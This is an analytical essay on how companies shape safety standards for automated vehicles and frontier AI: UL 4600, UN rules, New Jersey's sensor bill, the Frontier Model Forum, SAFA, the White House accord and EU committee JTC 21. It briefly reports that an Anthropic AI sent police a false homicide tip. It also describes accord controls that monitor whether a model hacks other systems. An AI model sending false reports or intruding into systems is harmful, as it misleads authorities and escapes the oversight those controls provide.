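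Replacing the levels would be harder. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use them. They found a mismatch between what J3016 covers and what these groups need, but concluded that proposing a clearly better scheme was "far from straightforward".

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires the developer to write a safety case. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." A company may use any sensors, computers and software it likes, as long as it can argue convincingly that the result is safe.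 Some AI developers now write safety cases for their models too.

Koopman also co-founded Edge Case Research, which sells tools and services for testing automated vehicles and validating their safety, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. Edge Case does not make cars, so it had no design to protect, but it stood to gain customers if more companies needed safety cases, much as UL earns fees from testing against its own standards. A consultant therefore has a reason to write a demanding standard, whereas a carmaker would be tempted to write one that its own car already meets.

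Koopman played a large part in writing the standard and also had a vote on it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. In a presentation to a mining-safety group, Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who worked at Edge Case, said the voting panel also included developers, suppliers, academics, government, insurers and assessors. The panel now has nearly 40 voting members, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard.

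The driverless-truck company Gatik, which bases its own safety case on UL 4600, praises the standard as "technology-agnostic". A small developer has more reason to complain about the cost, since a thorough safety case may cost about as much for 100 robotaxis as for 3,500. This fixed cost favours large companies, whatever design they use.

The weak point of UL 4600 is its assessment process. The standard requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can be an employee of the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. A team that has spent years on cameras may sincerely find its own argument for cameras convincing. Freedom to choose a design helps inventors, but the public benefits less from it if nobody outside the company tests the safety argument.

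### What company guidance became at ISO

Companies have also written guidance together. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which an SAE affiliate launched in 2019 with Ford, General Motors and Toyota, publishes voluntary best practices on subjects such as training test drivers and describing where a car can operate. Most of these cover process, so members can agree on them without agreeing on how to build the car. However, regulators may come to expect every company to follow practices that suit a large carmaker with a test department.

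In July 2019 Intel and ten other companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*. According to Intel's announcement, reproduced by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, the paper starts from 12 principles, derives from each the capabilities a safe car needs, and then identifies the parts of the system that provide them. The last step includes Mobileye's RSS model as one way to plan a lawful route that avoids collisions. Intel said the paper combined the industry's approaches so that "only the best and safest approach is taken". This was a large claim for the companies to make about their own methods, particularly as one of them owned RSS.

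ISO turned the paper into a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, in 2020. The report kept the paper's basic plan of starting from safety principles and working through design, verification and testing. But an ISO technical report cannot set requirements, so any of the companies' preferred methods that remained in it were not binding. ISO replaced it in 2025 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which has more weight.

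Engineers now use this specification alongside UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the two as complementary, because older car standards address faulty hardware and software but do not adequately cover systems that rely on machine learning. The companies' most lasting contribution was probably the outline, which can influence what evidence engineers collect but is much weaker than a rule requiring every car to use RSS.

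### Approval under United Nations rules

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the EU, use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. A United Nations forum writes many of the rules. Its Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first for a Level 3 system. It originally covered systems that kept a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over.

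Honda began leasing a Level 3 car for traffic jams in Japan that March, and Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under Regulation 157, in Germany, in December. Both countries had led the drafting of the regulation, but this is weak evidence of favouritism, because governments often send experts who know what their own carmakers are building, and those carmakers may simply have been ahead. The narrow scope had a safety reason, because a car at 120 km/h carries four times as much energy into a crash as one at 60. Still, that scope suited firms adding automation to ordinary cars and excluded driverless robotaxis, however safe they were.

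The UN forum raised the speed limit to 130 km/h in 2022 and adopted two much broader regulations on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 sets terms for approving automated cars, buses and lorries. The other is a global technical regulation. Its main requirements, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), are that manufacturers run a safety management system, write a safety case, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report on how their vehicles perform afterwards. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk.

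The new rules open the market to designs that Regulation 157 left out. The international carmakers' association, OICA, welcomed the drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That is unsurprising, since large carmakers already have departments that run management systems and prepare approval documents, while a start-up would have to build one.

Whoever reviews the safety case must also decide what counts as "unreasonable risk", which is the hardest judgement, and national authorities may interpret the term differently. At one meeting, a government representative described a domestic regulation that built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. Local companies may have more influence over those provisions than they had over the UN text. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules a beginning and warned against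 treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

### New Jersey's sensor rule

New Jersey's bill takes the opposite approach to UL 4600. Under the text that a state senate committee adopted on 11 May 2026, a driverless car in the three-year trial must have a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities". If the cameras fail, the other sensors must let the car detect and avoid obstacles while it comes to a safe stop. The bill does not name the other sensors. In practice they would be radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. Waymo's cars already carry all three types of sensor, while Tesla's rely on cameras alone.

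Tesla urged its supporters to lobby against the bill. In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, it called the bill "anti-competitive favoritism", said it "specifically bans Tesla", and asked for a "technology-neutral" bill based on outcomes. The page never mentions cameras, radar or lidar, so a reader would not learn which part of the bill Tesla's cars failed to meet. It cites New Jersey's 578 road deaths in a year and the large share of crashes caused by human error. These are reasons to want automated cars, but they do not show that cameras alone are enough.

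The page also objects that the bill offers no route to commercial service. But the May text lets an authorised company carry paying passengers without a driver during the trial, so this objection may refer to another version of the bill.

The bill's main sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, denied targeting Tesla. He said there was not yet enough evidence that "a single sensor with software can handle situations that humans can", according to InsideEVs. Waymo had objected to an earlier version because it required a driver in every car, which Waymo's lobbyist said would rule out the company's service for three years, according to Andrew Zwicker's *Hillsborough Lawmaker Introduces Bill to Establish Self-Driving Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025). The May text lets a company remove the driver after 50,000 miles of testing in the state without a major incident that was the car's fault. The revisions therefore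 left Waymo better off than Tesla, but this does not show that Waymo asked for the sensor clause.

The available safety data do not settle the matter. Waymo told legislators that its cars were responsible for 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to New Jersey 101.5. Even if that figure is exactly right, it doesn't show how Waymo's cars would perform without lidar. Electrek counted more than 3,500 driverless Waymo vehicles but only a handful of unsupervised Teslas, far too few for a useful comparison. Electrek also points to a test in which a camera-only car drove into a fake wall that a car with lidar detected. The test shows a real weakness, but in a situation that drivers rarely encounter.

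The bill's 50,000-mile test would reveal little about the risk of fatal accidents. Mobileye's estimate implies that human drivers have one fatal accident per 30 million miles, which is 600 times the length of the test, so a car much more dangerous than a human driver could easily complete it without killing anyone. Legislators who cannot measure how safe a car is have some excuse for requiring specific equipment instead.

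There is also a good engineering argument for mixing sensors. If one of ten cameras breaks, the others can cover for it, but a low sun or thick fog may blind several at once, and radar does not depend on light. The requirement for two additional kinds of sensor is harder to defend. A car with cameras and excellent lidar would not comply, even if the lidar alone could guide it safely to a stop. Legislators could justify the third kind of sensor by citing conditions in which cameras and lidar fail together, such as dense fog, but the bill also requires the state to ban driverless cars in extreme weather.

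The bill went to the senate's budget committee the day the text was adopted, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. In July, Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) still described it as a bill.

### How the rules divide the decision

The same camera-only robotaxi would face quite different demands under these rules.

| Rule | What its maker would have to do | Who makes the main judgement |
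|---|---|---|
| J3016, when a law uses it | Declare whether the system needs a human to watch the road | The maker |
| UL 4600 | Argue, with evidence, that cameras are enough | The maker's own experts, with an audit by an assessor who may be an employee |
| New UN rules | Write a safety case, pass tests and report on later performance | The national authority, where type approval applies |
| New Jersey's bill | Fit two more kinds of sensor | The legislature |

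New Jersey's design requirement is the most direct way to exclude a competitor, but also the easiest to notice. Anyone can read the clause and look up which sensors Tesla uses, and Tesla was campaigning against it. The bill's scope is less obvious. It covers only Levels 4 and 5, so Tesla could keep selling its supervised system in New Jersey without adding sensors.

A performance requirement would let Tesla keep its design if it worked. The state could disable a car's main cameras on a test track and require the car to avoid every obstacle on its way to a stop. A Tesla with a second, independent set of cameras might pass. If the state instead tested the car with a low sun shining into every camera at once, perhaps only a car with radar or lidar would pass. The choice of fault could decide the result, and both companies would lobby over it. But outsiders could help settle that argument, because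 they can measure how often drivers face a low sun and can repeat the test.

Process requirements such as UL 4600 attract less opposition because they let each company argue that its own design is safe. Influence then shifts to the assessor who judges that argument. An assessor who has worked only with lidar may demand far more evidence from a camera-only company, while a company's own employee may demand too little. Competitors and the public could check for either problem if they had access to the safety case and the assessor's reasons, but a company will usually want to keep the most informative parts secret.

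## Companies' part in writing frontier AI safety standards

Frontier AI developers also started with process requirements, which they wrote for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

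A framework lists a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each danger, it describes how the company will test its models, what result counts as crossing a threshold, and which safeguards the company will then add. A company might decide, for example, that once a model can substantially help a beginner make a known biological weapon, the company will block such answers and guard the model's parameters more closely against theft. The company picks the threshold itself and can change it later.

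A company's safety framework applies only to that company, so competitors can do something different. They will have less freedom if parts of the framework become part of a common standard, which several groups are now trying to write.

### From company policies to shared documents

Developers compare their frameworks mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Member firms fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum says it does not lobby. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so a consumer group cannot join, even if it has expertise in the risks.

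The Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Safety Frameworks* in November 2024 and a paper on thresholds three months later. According to its *Publications*, it followed these with a series of technical reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. When it introduced the series in April 2025, the Forum counted 12 major developers with published frameworks and saw this as "a growing industry consensus". Developers with published frameworks may still disagree about which results are too dangerous.

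The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, wrote in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering" the frameworks. That gives the Forum too much credit, since at least three members had published theirs before its first paper on the subject. It probably contributed most by writing a common description of what several companies were already doing.

A safety standard can turn one company's practice into a rule that suits other companies poorly. For example, a developer might promise to repeat its safety tests whenever it trains a model with four times the computing power of the last one it tested. If an industry association reports that its members commonly do this, a standards committee looking for something measurable might require it of everybody. The first developer would not have to change anything. But a rival that improves its models mainly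 by giving them better tools could reach a dangerous capability without triggering a test, and a company that trains very large models to forecast the weather might have to test them for knowledge of biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum also takes its members' views to the government. In September 2025 it commented on a standard for testing AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, was outlining for a private standards body to finish. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum offered NIST "the technical expertise of our member firms and the consensus we have developed". Because NIST was doing the drafting, the companies had to persuade an agency that would not have to meet the standard. The Forum's own reports face no such check, and they are not subject to ANSI's rules on public comment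 and written replies to objectors.

A standard based on company frameworks may also differ from one developed from another starting point. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks with international risk-management standards and found both differences and similarities.

### The INCITS project on frontier risks

On 16 June 2026, ANSI announced in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* a formal project in which the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a standards body that ANSI accredits, is to write a *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the distinct dangers they may pose to public safety and security, such as new cyber or biological threats.

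The word "unique" narrows the project considerably. Biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data would presumably fall outside it, because simpler AI systems cause them too. The remaining dangers are much the same as those in the companies' frameworks. This overlap could reflect the companies' influence, but governments also worry about biological and cyber threats.

ANSI did not name the project's proposer in its announcement, but the Forum is at least a prominent supporter. Meserole endorsed the planned standard in the announcement, and ANSI chose him to moderate a July discussion of it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

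The work falls under INCITS's AI committee. In late 2025 all four of its officers came from companies, according to INCITS's *AI*. The chair ran CertientAI, the vice-chair worked for Google, the secretary for the consultancy Accenture, and the international representative for Microsoft. The wider membership was more varied. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of participants from April 2024, included Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also the tractor maker John Deere, two universities, several federal agencies and a non-profit concerned with existential risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list, though Google has clearly joined since. The frontier project may also attract a different group from its parent committee.

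Because ANSI accredits INCITS, the committee must seek balance among interests and answer relevant objections. An outsider with a good argument therefore has more procedural rights at INCITS than at the Forum. But according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company is active in nine standards bodies and related groups. A researcher without a sponsor could not take part in nearly as many.

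The INCITS committee also represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, so its framework could become the American proposal for an international standard. The June announcement invited people to contribute but did not include a draft, so nobody can check the framework's clauses for favouritism.

### The Appia Foundation

The day after ANSI's announcement, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation to write specifications for checking AI systems. The Linux Foundation (2026) named 13 initial members, of which only OpenAI, Google and Microsoft develop frontier models. Seven others mostly use AI or build it into their products: Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric, Ericsson, Arm and Mastercard.

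Like the consultants behind UL 4600, the remaining three could gain customers if more buyers demanded assessments, which Appia could encourage. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia helps companies comply with AI rules, and Armilla AI works in AI insurance.

Appia's initial members did not include Anthropic, Amazon, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. Appia therefore could not claim at its launch to speak for frontier developers as a group, though these absences may mean little, since companies can join later.

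Appia's specifications will have two layers. As the names suggest, the Requirements and Guidance layer sets out what an organisation should do, and the Assessment Enablement layer helps an assessor check whether it has done so. An international standard might tell developers to test for "foreseeable misuse". An Appia specification could then set the kinds of misuse to test for, the number of attempts a tester makes and the share that may succeed. Those details could decide which models pass.

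Members are to write the specifications, which will be public. The Linux Foundation invited anyone who wanted to contribute to become a member, but did not explain in its announcement how members vote or what membership costs.

The most distinctive part of the plan is "evidence pass-through". For example, a software firm might build an assistant for hospital nurses on top of OpenAI's model. If OpenAI has shown that the model meets the relevant specifications, the firm can reuse that evidence and have only its own additions assessed. The hospital receives both sets of results.

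This could save a lot of repeated work, but it would also affect which model the software firm chooses. Suppose a full assessment costs $200,000, and reusing OpenAI's evidence cuts that to $40,000. A competing model without such evidence would have to save the firm $160,000 elsewhere to be as attractive, even if it were equally safe. Its developer could pay for an assessment too, but that is harder if it gives the model away as downloadable weights and earns nothing from each user.

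Reused evidence may also not match the final product. The nurses' assistant might be able to open patient records and send messages, while OpenAI's assessor tested the model without those tools. OpenAI wants assessors to disclose what tools a model had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and what resources they used. If Appia required this disclosure, the hospital could at least see the difference.

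### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He based the idea on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms.

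The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies had been discussing a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it together. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

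Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but too few people in the administration backed it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

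If this account is right, critics can't fairly call SAFA a scheme to escape federal oversight. But the companies designed it to work with a public partner, and without one, the firms that SAFA judges may also control it.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before their release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out safety promises they have made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough testing. Nobody had publicly explained how SAFA would enforce its rules.

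The scope clause may be the most important, because SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. At first, then, the standards would mainly burden the founders themselves, which would be an unlikely way to hurt competitors. Later, the clause could extend the standards to rivals that had no part in designing the tests.

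Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has an interest too. He asked who would be allowed to participate, and the working group had not yet settled SAFA's membership rules. It had discussed well-known candidates for senior posts, including former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, but had not approached all of them. Respected leaders might make SAFA more credible, but they could do little if the founding companies kept a majority of the votes.

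The three companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

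1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

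The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

As written, the third layer is stricter than UL 4600, which lets a company's own employee serve as the independent assessor. But the accord sets no tests or thresholds. Suppose a company decides to act only if a model helps with more than half of a tester's requests about biological weapons. An outside auditor could confirm that the company measures this carefully and reports it to the board, even though the threshold is too high.

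The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which left them to fill that gap themselves. SAFA would be one place to do so, although Meta, xAI and Nvidia were not among the companies planning it.

The government has since sent mixed signals about an industry body. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

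The task force has said that industry should lead on safety while it helps to shape the standards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency who wrote the article, expected Clayton to give the six companies "an implicit green light" for a self-regulatory organisation. His forecast is plausible because Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the self-regulatory organisation FINRA, but the government had not announced any approval.

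Later in October the task force took a firmer line on incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. It said that companies must report security incidents and remedy the harm, and that this was "not optional", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. This demand could overlap with SAFA's planned reporting rules.

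Officials have been more hostile to AI companies' request that Congress and federal regulators broadly exempt them from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In September, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

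Competitors that agree to slow down directly limit what they offer, but they can share a method for testing models without doing so. If SAFA used an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, the 2004 law on standards bodies might entitle SAFA, but not the companies behind it, to be judged under the rule of reason.

### How these texts could gain legal force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, created one opening for industry standards when it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

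This is much weaker than a presumption of conformity. A company does not have to adopt any particular standard, and adopting one doesn't earn it legal protection. It could probably satisfy the clause by explaining that it considered the Forum's reports but preferred its own methods. But if it promises in its framework to follow a Forum report on outside assessment and then ignores the report, California's attorney general can enforce that promise by seeking a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

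SB 53 does not define "industry-consensus best practices" or name a body that can establish them. ISO and IEC define a standard as requiring both consensus and approval by a recognised body. California's wording is looser, so the six members of the Forum could argue that their own agreement is enough, even if Cohere and every university objected. A court or the attorney general might disagree. Small developers are exempt from the framework requirement, but their customers may still ask why they do not follow what the largest companies call best practice.

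In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a framework that would write state laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress also copied the clause on best practices, industry texts would matter in every state. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

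| Text or body | Who writes | Who pays | Who votes | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum reports | The Forum and its member firms | Member firms | Member representatives govern the Forum | None directly; SB 53 may give them some weight | Published since 2023 |
| INCITS project | Committee participants | Mostly participants and their employers | Member organisations | Voluntary unless a law or contract cites it | Under way; no public draft known |
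| Appia specifications | Appia's members | Probably members | Not stated at launch | Voluntary; buyers could require them | Foundation launched in June |
| SAFA standards | To be decided | Probably industry | To be decided | None yet | Planned; no known launch |
| White House accord | Signed by Trump and six companies | Each company, for its own controls | No voting procedure | None; no penalties | Signed in September |

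CAISI could provide some of the public expertise that these arrangements lack. It is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI says tests by CAISI and its British counterpart led to concrete improvements in its systems, and it wants Congress to strengthen CAISI. Under OpenAI's plan, such national institutions would agree on test methods and accept one another's evidence, and private assessors would do much of the checking.

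That would suit OpenAI, which already works with both institutes and could avoid separate tests in every country. The public would also get testers who are not paid by a developer. But companies seem to prefer a testing body to a licensing agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress this year that he would rather see it fund testing than create a formal approval system, according to The Next Web (2026).

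Several developers, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed in principle to let the government test their models before launch. In July they were discussing with officials how to replace case-by-case negotiation with defined benchmarks. Those benchmarks could matter more than a company's seat on any committee. If CAISI develops them with its own staff and computers, it can check whether a company's preferred test misses dangerous models or fails safe ones. If it has to use the companies' tests, it may only be able to confirm that the companies ran them correctly.

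## Companies' part in writing the European Union's AI standards

In the European Union, private AI standards will have a more direct legal effect than any of the American texts. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. A provider must, for example, use representative data and reduce risks to an acceptable level. Legislators left details such as what counts as "representative" or "acceptable" to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.

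In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing them. According to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*, the committee had published or begun 40 projects by November 2025, 31 of them meant to support the AI Act. Frontier models come under a separate Code of Practice, but a frontier model inside a hiring tool becomes part of a high-risk system, which the standards cover.

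A firm that follows one of these standards gains a presumption of conformity once the Commission has approved the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A seller of hiring software, for example, would no longer have to persuade regulators that its own definition of "representative" data is good enough. Most providers of high-risk systems also do the conformity assessment themselves, so the people who write the standard may have more influence over the product than any outside inspector.

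### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards in April 2025. The Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were to start, according to a Council of the EU timeline. The two bodies also missed the later deadline.

To save time, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments, before an enquiry open to the public. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual formal vote and publish the standard, with a target of late 2026. JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

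That last step matters most to an excluded firm, because a biased test it spotted during the enquiry could be published anyway, and the firm might spend years failing it before the next version came out. Under ANSI's rules, by contrast, the committee must answer relevant objections before it approves the text. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers and small firms. But choosing experts who were already active favoured people whose employers could afford to keep them involved.

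Some of the standards are still unfinished. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published in 2026, but the risk management standard as still in draft. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that part of another standard, on trustworthiness, reached the enquiry stage only this spring.

The EU therefore postponed the duties. Under an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027, and those built into other products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one reason for the delay was to ensure companies had standards to follow before the duties began.

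### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one for its January 2025 study, *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other members had named in posts, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages. It also interviewed more than ten people involved in the work.

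Of the 143 members identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

The list was incomplete, as the researchers acknowledged. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (if all 57 worked elsewhere) to 68% (if none did). An obvious source of bias is that consultants looking for clients have more to gain than civil servants from mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, although the researchers saw no reason to expect bias in who advertises membership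 online.

The European Commission's account of industry's share has changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of respondents. It gave no response rate and did not explain who counted as independent, so the category might have included self-employed consultants with clients such as Microsoft.

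| Group | People counted | Share from companies or consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, Corporate Europe Observatory's list | 143 | 55% |
| JTC 21, its own survey | Not stated | Less than half |
| French national committee | Not stated | 56% |
| British national committee | 89 | 50% |
| Dutch national committee | 52 | 58% |

*Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet) takes the national figures from the same study. They come from the few countries that publish lists of their members, so they don't depend on LinkedIn. They may also matter more, because the national delegations are the ones that vote. The EU changed the law in 2022 so that only national bodies can make decisions on standards the Commission has requested. According to Hennessy and Mügge, the Commission was worried that some multinationals had gained too many votes in ETSI, Europe's telecommunications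 standards body.

A company with offices in seven countries can join seven national committees. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries make much the same point, then realising that they "all have the same line manager". IEEE dealt with a similar problem in its mobile broadband group by giving each organisation one vote. JTC 21 has no such rule because its votes belong to countries. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

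Membership figures are a poor guide to who writes the text. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Those five could all be from Microsoft, or all be professors. The working group on risk and quality management has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. Small Business Standards is one of four organisations that the EU funds to represent weaker interests; the others represent consumers, workers and the environment. The four share about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not just AI, and none of them can vote.

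CEN-CENELEC says in its defence that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. In a statement annexed to the Commission's February 2026 reply, it also said that it had informed the public more than was customary, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But its rules keep working documents inside the organisation, and participants may not reveal who else attended a meeting or whom those people work for. The public would need the drafts and the comments on them to see whose wording was adopted.

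### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that such standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor work on them in detail.

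The Commission replied that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission would also review the final texts but would not dictate their technical content. The European Parliament and national governments could object after that review.

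The Commission's arguments on secrecy were less convincing. The campaigners wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including rules that make affiliations public and require consultants to name their clients. The Commission objected that members of its own groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this requirement would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but a committee can require people to disclose conflicts without excluding them, as IEEE does. The Commission also said that it did not hold the experts' affiliations, because CEN-CENELEC's platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert.

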